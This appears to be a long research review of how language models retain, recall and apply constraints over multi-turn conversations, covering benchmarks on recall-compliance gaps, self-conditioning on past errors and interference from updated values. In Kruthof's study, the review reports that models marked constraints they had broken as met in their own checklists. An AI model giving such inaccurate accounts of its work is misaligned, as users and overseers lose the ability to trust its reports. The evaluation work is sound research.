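The assistant planning the conference had the Friday rule from the start and agreed to it. When a task is split over several turns, the assistant commits to an answer before it knows the requirements and then has to give that answer up. A model could be good at following an early rule but bad at giving up an early answer. The models tested in SEQUOR followed a newly stated constraint at turn 41 about as well as at turn 1, but each question there was new, so they had no earlier answer to give up.

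Split tasks are therefore a limited test of whether a model keeps long-running commitments. A model that always asked for missing details before answering might do very well on them and still break an earlier rule against scheduling panels on Friday afternoon. A model that never forgot a rule could also fail split tasks because it wouldn't abandon its first draft.

Some results from these studies do show how models use older material. In Laban's summary task, the user adds documents at each turn and the model cites its sources. By the eighth turn, documents from the latest message received 20% of the citations, while those from the second or third received 8%. Documents from the first message were also cited more often than those in between. Laban and colleagues found this pattern in all 15 models. They say it was typically milder in the stronger ones, which is what one would expect if limited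 capacity were the cause, but they don't give figures for individual models.

Intent-Eval's neutral questions come closest to testing a commitment. The user states a requirement, the conversation stays on it for two messages without changing it, and the final answer must still meet it. Adding these questions lowered the score by 4.4 points, compared with 36.3 for splitting the task over several turns. Even the 4.4-point drop may have little to do with forgetting, because the questions also give the model two more chances to answer before it has the rest of the task.

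## Whether models forget a constraint or recall it and break it

Intent-Eval's neutral questions lowered accuracy a little, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had forgotten the requirement or could recall it and broke it anyway. Asking the model would show which happened, except that the question and answer would be added to the transcript and could change what the model does next.

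Zhu and Yuan avoid this with a forked probe. In one copy of the conversation, the user makes the next ordinary request, and in the other, the user asks the model to list every instruction in force.

A fork has four possible outcomes, because the model may or may not state the rule in one copy and may or may not follow it in the other. In one of the published examples, every reply had to end with its exact word count in brackets. GPT-5.4-mini answered a question about the weather without the count but stated the rule correctly in the other copy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a count in its answer but refused to state the rule.

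For each case *i*, let *r*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if the model restates the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if its reply follows the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Over *n* cases, the *recall-compliance gap* is the share in which the model recalls the rule and breaks it:

Gap = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(1 − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>)

The reverse mismatch, a rule followed but not restated, is (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> (1 − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>)*b*<sub>*i*</sub>. Zhu and Yuan also report the sum of the two, which is the average of |*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>|. They compare recall and compliance case by case because averages can hide both mismatches. If each occurred in ten cases out of 100, average recall would equal average compliance even though the two differed in 20 cases.

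### One rule for twelve turns

Zhu and Yuan's benchmark, StateTrack-Bench, gives the model one rule per conversation. The rule may be a numerical limit, a format, a persona, a fact to remember, or a condition such as never recommending a product above $50. The user then asks related questions without repeating the rule, and some of them make it harder to follow. For example, if every reply must have exactly three bullet points, the user might ask for the pros and cons of several approaches.

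The test covers seven models at five depths from turn 3 to turn 12, with 125 scored replies per model. A reply passes only if it follows the rule and does what the user asked. Zhu and Yuan call the score retention. The recall columns below cover only failed replies.

| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 12 | All depths | Failures | Rule recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | – |
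| GPT-5.4-mini | 96% | 100% | 98.4% | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 92% | 96% | 96.0% | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 92% | 96% | 95.2% | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 96% | 94.4% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 88% | 90.4% | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 54% | 62.4% | 47 | 43 |

With one rule and twelve turns, average retention barely fell, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Only Gemini's retention fell much, and the model was already failing a third of the time at turn 3.

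Both smaller models scored higher than the larger model from the same company, but each difference amounts to five replies out of 125, and Zhu and Yuan found no significant differences among the top five models. GPT-5.4-mini's high rank is also doubtful, because its scores for the five types of rule average 89%, not 98.4%. Larger models had no visible advantage on this test, but it is too easy for most of these models to reveal one.

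Models could restate the rule after 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%). Gemini accounts for more than half of the failures, but without it the share is still 84.4% (27 of 32). Zhu and Yuan conclude that the main problem is applying the rule, not remembering it.

Their own follow-up checks make that share less certain. In one, they scored 70 replies separately for the rule and the task. Thirty failed on the combined score, but only 13 of those broke the rule. The other 17 followed it and got the task wrong. If the main test had a similar mix, many of its "recalled but broken" cases would be nothing of the kind. (The published prompt for the judging model asks only about the rule, which would remove this problem but contradicts the paper's description of the score.)

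The main test also asked for the rule only after a failed reply, while the 70-reply check asked every time. Its results for individual models add up to these totals:

| | Reply follows the rule | Reply breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model restates the rule | 47 | 3 |
| Model doesn't restate it | 10 | 10 |

In this sample, models followed a rule without restating it more often than they restated a rule and broke it. Claude and Gemini account for 19 of the 20 cases in which a model didn't restate the rule. Gemini never restated it in ten attempts, although it had done so after 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. In at least one case Claude refused to restate the rule, perhaps because developers often train models not to disclose their instructions. Not restating a rule is therefore weak evidence that a model has forgotten it.

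### Up to fifty turns

A pilot tested three of the models up to turn 50 in 40 scenarios. Retention fell from 100% at turn 12 to 95% at turn 50 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash, from 96% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4, and from 54% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The turn-12 figures match those from the main test, so part of each drop could come from the change of scenarios. Between turns 20 and 50, GPT-5.4 fell from 37 successes in 40 to 33, which could easily be chance.

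A second check had fewer cases per model but a better design. It left out Gemini, used code to check only the rule, and ran both branches of the fork every time. Six models followed the rule in 94.4% of cases at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. GPT-5.4 followed 11 of its 12 rules at both turn 12 and turn 50. At turn 50, the two sibling models from OpenAI followed the rule equally often, as did the two from DeepSeek.

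In this check, seven of the 72 replies at turn 50 broke the rule, and the models could restate it in all seven cases. In five of those cases, the rule required the model to count something in its own reply. This is the paper's clearest evidence for the recall-compliance gap, but it also suggests an ordinary cause, which is that language models are bad at counting words as they write. Vasileva found that compliance with such rules suffers most even when everything comes in one message.

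### Research proposals under pressure

In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) asked seven models to design scientific studies from 38 briefs. Each brief sets five to eight hard constraints, such as a budget or a minimum sample, and rules out a few additions. In the one-shot condition, the model writes its proposal in reply to a single message. The neutral condition has six turns, and the user mostly says "Continue." In the pressured condition, the user asks for something more novel, then a stronger design, then one more component. Both longer conditions end with a request for a final proposal in the same format as the one-shot version.

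After each of the first five turns, the model was asked, in a separate copy of the conversation, to reproduce the brief's constraints. Recall was close to perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro initially scored lower, but Kruthof found that a length limit had cut off its answers, and it scored 100% when allowed to finish.

Kruthof's *knows-but-violates* rate is the share of pressured runs in which the model recalls at least 80% of the brief but its final proposal falls short on a hard constraint. Every run passed the recall threshold, so the rate equals the share of proposals that fell short. It ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as judge. "Violates" is a strong word for most of these cases, because about 91% of those identified by Opus scored three out of four, which means the proposal stretched a constraint or handled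 it ambiguously.

The share of proposals that fell short rose sharply under pressure but not with extra neutral turns. Across all models, 33.2% of one-shot proposals fell short, compared with 31.3% after six neutral turns and 53.2% after six pressured ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell short in 27.6% of neutral runs and 76.3% of pressured ones, and Llama in 52.6% and 93.4%. Because a third of proposals were deficient even without a conversation, the knows-but-violates rate on its own greatly overstates the effect of pressure.

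The timing also looks unlike gradual forgetting. When Opus scored each turn separately, the share of Flash-Lite's pressured proposals that fell short rose from 42.1% at turn 1 to 78.9% at turn 2, when the user first asked for something "more novel", and then to 86.8% at turn 5. The initial instructions told models to refuse any refinement that would break a constraint, but a model might still give the latest request more weight. Kruthof leaves open whether this explains the rise.

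Four people, including Kruthof, rated a sample of the proposals without knowing which model or condition they came from. They agreed with the automatic judge that pressure does harm. The average score they gave fell from 3.69 out of 4 in the one-shot condition to 2.59 under pressure, and the share of proposals with an outright violation rose from 7.7% to 36.6%. But they found many problems the judge missed. Among 486 constraint checks that both made, the raters marked 61 as stretched or violated and the judge marked 26. The raters differed a lot in strictness, with one flagging 15 violations in a set of 55 proposals and another flagging 86 in a different set.

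The human labels are less clear about the neutral condition. Its average score was 3.00, well below the one-shot average, and three of 14 proposals had a violation, compared with two of 26. These samples are too small to overturn the automatic result, but extra turns alone may still do some harm. The conversations were also short, at six turns, and the longest transcript filled only 6.3% of the model's context window, so the study can't show what happens in long conversations.

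In one transcript, Flash-Lite repeatedly broke a constraint that it could sometimes recall correctly. The brief, about measles outbreaks, excluded counties with fewer than 10,000 residents. Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 in its first proposal and repeated the wrong number in every later checklist, marking the constraint as met. When probed after turns 1, 3 and 5, it gave the correct number, but after turns 2 and 4 it gave 1,000. Because the error appeared in the first reply, it didn't begin with forgetting over the conversation, though it later sometimes affected recall as well.

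Self-checking didn't catch such errors. Kruthof examined 282 cases in which a model from one of the commercial developers had stretched or broken a constraint. In 229 of them, the model included the constraint in its final checklist. It marked the constraint as met in 223 of those cases and never marked it as unmet.

### When the question is itself a reminder

Forking keeps the recall question from affecting the reply under test, but the question still directs the model to the rule, so a correct answer doesn't show that the rule influenced that reply. Kruthof accepts that the probe doesn't test memory, since the brief is still in the transcript.

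For at least one system, the objection is largely right. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested whether assistants use preferences and facts that invented users had revealed in earlier chats. They might ask in one session whether the user has seasonal allergies, and in another for a plan for a spring picnic. They examined 722 cases in which GPT-4o-mini, using the memory program Mem0, answered the direct question correctly but did not use the fact in a task that depended on it. Adding the relevant part of the old chat to the request fixed 31% of the cases. Stating the fact in a plain sentence fixed another 53%, and the remaining 16% still failed.

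Mem0 searches its records using the user's message, so a question about allergies is more likely to bring up the user's allergy than a request for a picnic plan is. A chat model with the whole transcript in its input doesn't run this search, but its attention could work in a similar way. Xiang increased a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's attention to an instruction to answer only in French. Over eight turns, the share of conversations entirely in French rose from 78% to between 84% and 91%. With 32 conversations per setting, that is at most four more conversations, but it fits the idea that the model still had the instruction and gave it too little weight.

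If the constraint has too little influence on the model's output, a reminder beside the task should help. In StateTrack-Bench, an explicit reminder fully restored compliance in about 49 of the 79 failed cases, though some might have recovered without it. Mittal found that adding five arithmetic problems to a prompt lowered compliance with a formatting rule from 86–89% to 67–72%. With the rule under a capitalised heading and a reminder at the end, compliance was at least 92.6%. However, the reminder prompts also left out the original writing task, which probably made the rule easier to follow.

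Reminders helped less in Kruthof's study. Making the model review the brief after turns 2 and 4 lowered the knows-but-violates rate from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. Restating the ledger in DRIFT-Bench also had mixed effects. A reminder can get a model to follow a rule it was neglecting, but it can't make the model better at working out a seating plan, and it may not stop the model from favouring the user's latest request.

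### What "forgetting" and "retrieval" leave out

People also say "I forgot" when they knew they had to post a letter but walked past the postbox. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right moment prospective memory, and Mittal applies the term to language models. The term describes the assistant's mistake with the Friday panel better than plain forgetting does. But it doesn't fit a model that counts its words incorrectly, or one that exceeds a budget because the user wants a more impressive study.

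Even when a model can find everything it needs, a long input may make it worse at using the information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text between the information in a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the inserted text was replaced with blank spaces. The effect varied a lot among stronger models, and GPT-4o still added up lists of numbers perfectly after 30,000 blanks. The experiment tested problem solving rather than obeying a standing rule, but it does show that a model can recite information and still fail to use it.

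Models don't always remember the constraints, either. *StateWise* had Llama 3.1 8B, before any special training, write out the rules in force before each answer. Its lists matched the true set 0.3% of the time, and it followed the rules less well than when it wrote no lists. This doesn't contradict StateTrack-Bench, because matching a whole set of changing rules is much harder than restating one rule. But the high recall of strong models given one fixed rule may not carry over to weaker models or longer lists. The gap between recalling a constraint and following it can also depend on the task. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) found only a modest difference overall between how often models acknowledged a user's correction and how often they acted on it, with the clearest mismatch in coding.

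More capable models seem better at acting on what they recall. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini acted on 16% of the preferences it could recall, GPT-4o on 32%, Gemini 3.1 Flash on 57% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about two thirds. Each history was only about 30,000 tokens long, so it fitted easily into every model's window. A capacity limit would produce this improvement with capability, although the models also differ in maker and age. Seeing that a pollen allergy matters for a picnic also takes some inference, whereas the Friday rule was an explicit instruction.

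## Experiments that edit the conversation history

Editing a model's earlier replies can show whether accuracy falls because the transcript gets longer or because the model's mistakes accumulate in it. If every earlier reply is corrected and the questions get no harder, any remaining drop in accuracy comes from length. Adding errors to the replies while keeping the length the same then shows the effect of the mistakes.

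### Keeping a running sum

Sinha and colleagues did this with a running-total task. The first message contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each later message names one word, and the model replies with the total of the values of all words named so far. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the user's messages supply the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan. In the main experiment, it must give the total without writing out any reasoning.

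The smaller models in the study were Qwen3 at four sizes, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 at three, from 4 to 27 billion. All except the two 4-billion-parameter models got almost every first total right. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within the first 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant success rate would do that badly only if it got about 95.5% of turns right or fewer.

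One early mistake makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also measured *turn accuracy*, which is how often the model correctly added the new value to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Turn accuracy also fell as the runs continued, which means the models were making new mistakes more often.

Larger models lasted longer in both families, as expected if capacity is the limit. Extra knowledge can't explain the difference, because the task needs none. The difficulty of a single step can't explain it either, because most of the smaller models could also do a single step.

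Models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up values or only had to add two numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look up the values. The models could evidently still use the dictionary in the first message, so they hadn't lost access to old text.

### A correct history and a corrupted one

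Suppose the dictionary gives *alarm* the value 88, *coach* −31, *doubt* −64, *cable* −32 and *could* 25. The table shows two versions of the model's first four replies. Sinha and colleagues call a history without errors "healed".

| Word from the user | Value | Healed history | Corrupted history |
|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| coach | −31 | 57 | 61 (wrong) |
| doubt | −64 | −7 | −3 |
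| cable | −32 | −39 | −30 (wrong) |

The third corrupted total counts as correct because 61 − 64 is −3. The fourth should have been −35. The user then sends *could*, and the model has to look up its value, 25, and add it to the last total. The correct answer is −14 after the healed history and −5 after the corrupted one. The two transcripts are equally long and the sums equally easy, so if models answer correctly more often after the healed history, the planted errors must be the cause.

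Sinha and colleagues ran this comparison at turn 100. With a healed history, the smaller models were less accurate than at turn 1, but the loss shrank as model size increased, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect. With errors in the history, accuracy fell at every size, including in those three models, and it fell further as the share of errors rose.

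The paper calls this effect *self-conditioning*. It proposes that the effect occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their input, which would explain why size doesn't help and may even strengthen the effect.

A falling depth curve can therefore combine two kinds of loss, only one of which scale removes. DRIFT-Bench can't separate the two, because each model saw its own earlier arrangements. A weak model's late transcripts must have been full of errors, while a stronger model had fewer to imitate. Both curves would fall, and the stronger model's would start higher, even if neither model forgot any constraints.

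### Reasoning before answering

Self-conditioning isn't necessarily permanent. When Sinha and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many errors the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Thinking mode therefore removed the effect without a larger model, at least on this task. Sinha and colleagues describe their findings as observations about current models, "not inherent properties of transformers".

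It offers two possible reasons. The first is that Qwen3 learned to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning behind earlier replies, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In their reasoning, the models didn't refer to their earlier totals. If they recalculated the sum from the user's messages instead, they would answer −14 in both versions of the example. Turn accuracy would count that answer as wrong after the corrupted history, so the stable scores are a little hard to interpret.

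Gemma 3 models that worked step by step still became less accurate when their histories contained errors. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context window sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking.

There is also some evidence that deleting old reasoning can do harm. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b calculate MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 calls to simple tools, carrying four long numbers from each call to the next. When its earlier reasoning stayed in the transcript, the model produced the right checksum in 21 of the 34 runs that it finished. Another 71 runs ended without a checksum, some of them abandoned during development. When the software removed the reasoning, the success rate fell sharply. A model that uses its reasoning as working notes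 evidently needs to keep them, whereas in the running-sum task the visible replies already contain the total.

### Reasoning models can still copy mistakes

Later experiments suggest that the fix is less general. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with a wrong solution, and told them to check the solution before writing their own. The table averages the models' scores over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

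| Model | Without a draft | With one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.7% | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 26.8% |

Both Qwen3 models lost about 15 points, although thinking had protected models in their family from losing accuracy when given wrong totals. The setting may explain the difference, since a model that keeps a running sum can ignore its old answers, while this prompt directs the model to an old answer. Warning the models that the draft was wrong didn't restore their accuracy, and in an arithmetic puzzle their new solutions still resembled the draft.

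Cheng and colleagues conclude that scale does not substantially reduce the effect. The Qwen3 results support this, but the smaller gpt-oss model lost 33 points and the larger one lost 14. The two strongest models lost almost nothing, but they had an advantage. The researchers chose problems that some weaker, openly available models sometimes got wrong, and most of these were easy for the strongest models.

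*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to a conversation, in which the assistant gives a wrong answer one or more times, the user doesn't object, and the user then asks the same question again. On problems about shapes, accuracy fell by an average of 37% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three declined, including Gemini, which reasons before it answers. Repetition made the decline worse in three small models, where accuracy dropped by 10% to 42% after one wrong answer and by 24% to 62% after five, depending on the model and subject. The wrong answers were random choices from the options, so the models were copying mistakes they might never have made themselves.

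### Length and errors in longer tasks

Models that act in a simulated environment have a similar problem, because their failed actions stay in the transcript. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of the games in which it made no invalid moves, but only 6.7% of those in which invalid moves and the resulting error messages took up at least 40% of the transcript. Much of that gap is probably due to harder games causing more errors.

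Wang, An and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the transcript itself in *The Cost of Failure* by stopping games partway through and inserting one to three invalid moves that left the game unchanged. In matching copies, they inserted neutral turns with the same number of tokens. Invalid moves lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 percentage points, and neutral turns lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9. The average drop was 6.3 points for invalid moves and 3.6 for neutral turns, so length accounted for slightly more than half of the drop after invalid moves. Errors therefore played a much smaller role than one might expect from Sinha and colleagues, who read descriptions of failed ALFWorld runs and judged that 48% resembled self-conditioning.

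A model can also continue from an earlier error without becoming more likely to make new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3 models a 400-step clerical task with thinking switched off. At each step, the model numbered a record, added two integers and said whether the record's code had appeared before. Qwen3-8B never misnumbered a record in 8,000 steps. When Serval added ten to one of its record numbers, the model continued counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It still added one correctly at each later step, so turn accuracy would not have declined. When Serval stated the true count before every message, the model returned to it within two steps.

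Recognising a repeated code is more like remembering what a user said, since the original may be 300 steps back. Larger models were much better at this. Among runs with no such errors up to step 173, the chance of a first one was about 1.3% per step for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.16% at 14 billion and 0.05% at 32 billion. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier errors of any kind, Qwen3-8B's errors also became more frequent late in the task. That fits a loss of accuracy from length that doesn't depend on past mistakes, but there were only five such late errors on each of two computers. Later steps were also harder, because the model had seen more codes and some repeats were further apart.

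### Replacing replies in split tasks

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* ran a similar experiment on split tasks, which allow more varied work. It took finished conversations with five models, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The user's messages, which contained the whole task, stayed the same.

Removing the models' earlier replies raised their average score across 2,973 conversations from 0.550 to 0.577 on a 0-to-1 scale. The gain of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is probably real but small. Splitting the tasks had lowered these models' scores by about 0.19 on average, so removing the replies recovered roughly a seventh of the loss. The recovery would probably have been much larger if early wrong answers were the main reason that split tasks fail, as the results of Laban and colleagues suggested.

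The average combines large gains and large losses. Scores on tool calls rose by 0.223, while scores on code fell by 0.133 and DeepSeek V3.2's average fell by 0.149. On the pass-or-fail tasks, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Deleting all the old replies removes useful work along with the mistakes. A model might also imitate the edited transcript, in which it seems to have answered everything with one word.

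The gain didn't come from shortening the transcript. In 264 of the conversations, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The short version raised scores by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068. The lengths matched only approximately because the researchers counted words rather than tokens.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on real conversations. A judging model flagged about 14% of GPT-5.2's replies for wrongly carrying something over from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or a piece of code that no longer applied. The researchers took the 96 cases in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and generated new answers, none of which the judging model flagged.

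In this test, the judge was looking for mistakes copied from earlier replies, and the replacement left nothing relevant to copy. The result confirms where those mistakes came from, but it doesn't show that length is harmless. On split arithmetic problems, which have right answers, removing the old replies recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

### Editing one reply at a time

If some old replies are useful and others are harmful, removing only the harmful ones should help. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tests this by replacing a single reply with "Acknowledged" and having the model regenerate all its later replies to the same user messages. The test is repeated for each reply, starting from the original conversation each time. In 151 of 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these edits raised the final score.

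That percentage applies only to conversations in which the model had done well when given the task in one message and clearly worse when the task was split across several. The researchers started with 977 of these and took up to eight for each combination of model and task. In a pass-or-fail task, every selected conversation had therefore failed, so an edit could only leave the score unchanged or improve it.

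Each conversation also had about six chances to improve, and split conversations vary between runs even at temperature zero. If each rewrite of a failed conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, six independent attempts would produce at least one success 47% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>6</sup>). The study found at least one success in 48.4% of the pass-or-fail conversations.

A control experiment shows that luck doesn't fully explain the improvement from editing a reply. For 40 failed or degraded conversations with Qwen3-14B, the researchers generated the later replies twice, once after replacing the chosen reply and once after leaving it alone. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average, with a confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.154. The edited version scored higher in 57 of the 219 comparisons, the original scored higher in 35, and there was no difference in 127. Replacing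 all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations had a much larger effect, raising scores by 0.358 over simply rewriting the last reply.

A model's old replies can keep a failing conversation from recovering, but few failures seem to depend on a single bad reply. An edit's effect had almost no relation to its distance from the final message, so harmful replies weren't concentrated near the end.

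### How far a running sum resembles a commitment

In the conference example, the user never asks the assistant to calculate anything from its last reply. If one timetable breaks the Friday rule, the assistant can still go back to the user's message and get the next timetable right. In a running sum, using the latest total is the easiest way to account for all the earlier numbers, so the model has good reason to rely on its own replies.

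Because of this difference, a remedy that works for one task can fail for the other. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B kept its running sum correct for longer when the software showed it only the most recent turns. This works because the model doesn't need the earlier totals once it has the latest one. In the conference example, dropping older turns would eventually delete the Friday rule.

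The dictionary is more like a standing instruction than the sum is, because it appears once at the start and the model has to apply it at every turn. Models looked up its values almost perfectly over long runs, so a user's first message can remain usable for a long time. But each request included the word to look up, whereas a request for a timetable doesn't mention the rule about Friday.

Self-conditioning could still affect standing instructions. After a few replies that omit a required word count, a model might treat the omission as normal. This could help explain why accuracy fell with length in SEQUOR but not in ComplexIF, where other models wrote the earlier replies. The two tests also differ in many other ways, however. To test the explanation directly, researchers could take SEQUOR's fifty-turn conversations with one constraint, correct every earlier reply that broke it, and have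 the model write the fiftieth reply again, with thinking switched on and off.

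## Old values that interfere with new ones

The Friday rule stays the same throughout the conference example, but users also change their minds. Suppose these messages about the keynote are spread over a conversation:

- "Keynote at ten on Thursday, please."
- "Can we push it to eleven?"
- "Her train gets in late, so make it two."
- "She's found an earlier train. Half past nine."

If the assistant now puts the keynote at two, an old value has interfered with the latest one, which psychologists call *proactive interference*. If the user asks what time they first chose and the assistant answers "eleven", a newer value has interfered with the first one, which is *retroactive interference*.

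To follow a changed constraint, a model has to resist proactive interference. Keeping an old constraint is closer to resisting retroactive interference, because the model has to retain something said early despite similar material that comes later. This second match is looser because in the tests the model has to recall a first value that later ones have replaced, while the Friday rule is still in force.

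### Keeping track of 46 changing items

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) had models read a stream of entries such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: dune". The stream mixed entries from 46 categories, and each category took between 3 and 400 values in turn. The models then had to give the latest value for every category.

Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of values per category, *N*:

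*A*(*N*) ≈ *a* − *b* log *N*

Going from 10 values to 20 therefore lowered accuracy by about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 200. When there were few values, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. As the number of values grew, the wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually many had never appeared in it.

Input length can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell when the stream stayed the same length and the model had to report on more categories. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked about two categories, but its accuracy fell below 5% when it was asked about all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that models have a limited capacity for resisting interference, similar to human working memory, and that extra categories, updates and longer values all use it up. The result also shows that much of the difficulty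 comes from requesting 46 answers at once, whereas a user who asks about the keynote wants only one.

If capacity is the limit, larger models should do better, and they did to some extent. Across 30 open models, size and context-window length together explained 26% of the variation in resistance to interference, and window length had no significant effect. Among models with windows of similar length, size explained 67% of the variation.

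Instructions to forget the earlier values raised accuracy by less than 10 points at 100 updates. Wang and Sun got much better results with a fake ending, an inserted exchange in which the user asks for the current values, the assistant answers, and the user starts a new list. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it had with 30 to 45. Models can evidently set old values aside to some degree when the transcript makes those values look like part of a finished task, so the capacity isn't entirely fixed.

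### The first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used almost the same task to compare both kinds of interference. The 39 models they tested read streams with 3 to 300 values for each of 46 categories and had to recall either the first values or the latest ones. Average recall of the first value was 94% with three values per category, 96% with 50, 73% with 100 and 25% with 300. Recall of the latest value fell from 94% to 3% over the same range.

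They summarise each model's results in an *endurance score*, the area under its accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale:

*E* = ∫ *A*(*N*) d(log<sub>10</sub>(*N* + 1)), from *N* = 3 to *N* = 300

A model that was always right would score about 188. Because of the logarithm, the range from 3 to 10 values accounts for 23% of the maximum, while the range from 200 to 300 accounts for only 9%. The table gives the scores for some of the models.

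| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 113.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128.3 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 134.6 | 87.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 138.7 | 100.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 141.7 | 57.2 |

All 39 models scored higher on first values than on latest ones. Model size explained 49% of the variance in first-value scores but only 6% of the variance in latest-value scores, and the latter effect was not statistically significant.

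Chattaraj and Raj infer that two mechanisms are involved. On their account, a larger network can store more values without overlap, so the first one is retained. Finding the latest value depends on how attention selects among competing values, and extra parameters don't change that. They also note that the two scores are only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.21) and that the errors differ. With 200 or more values, latest-value accuracy was above 85% in some sessions and below 5% in others, while first-value accuracy was stable.

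Some of this evidence is weak. The confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so a moderate correlation is still possible. The two types of error are also fairly similar. The model gave no value in 51% of first-value errors and 42.5% of latest-value errors, and most of the other errors were wrong values from the right category. Chattaraj and Raj accept that one process with two bottlenecks could produce the same results.

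### Problems with the size comparison

The sizes of the commercial models are estimates, and some are hard to believe. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano all count as 2.5 trillion parameters, although OpenAI sells them as different sizes. o3-mini counts as 2 trillion and o4-mini as 30 billion. Errors this large could easily hide a link with size or create a false one.

The Llama 3 models have published sizes, and their results don't fit well with the conclusion that size doesn't affect recall of the latest value. Between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the latest-value score rose from 1 to between 87 and 100, while the first-value score rose only from 126 to between 135 and 139. The benefit wasn't consistent, though, because the 405-billion-parameter model scored only 57 on the latest value.

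Some of the scores also look wrong. GPT-5 recalled 38% of first values when each category had 300 values. Even if it had recalled every first value at smaller loads, joining the measured points with straight lines would give it a score of at most 182, but its reported score is 186.4. Five models from three companies also share a first-value score of exactly 162.5, which is an unlikely coincidence when each session uses a fresh random stream.

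o1's latest-value score of 22.0 is odd in another way. It is what a model would get by answering perfectly with three values per category and never being right with ten or more. Picking one of ten values at random would be right 10% of the time. If o1 really did worse than that, it may have misunderstood the question or answered in a form that the scoring program misread.

### Is the weakness architectural?

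*Learning to Forget* (2026) argues that old values interfere with new ones because of the model's architecture. Standard attention includes every earlier entry in every computation, with "no mechanism for selective inhibition". Chattaraj and Raj add that early text has an advantage because all later text can draw on it.

Claude 4.5 Opus's results count against any strong version of this argument. It is a transformer, like every other model in the study, yet its two scores are only 8 points apart. If its accuracy never rose as the load increased, it must still have recalled at least 72% of the latest values when each category had 100 values. It could have failed completely at 300, because that load has so little weight in the score, but few conversations contain 300 versions of the same value.

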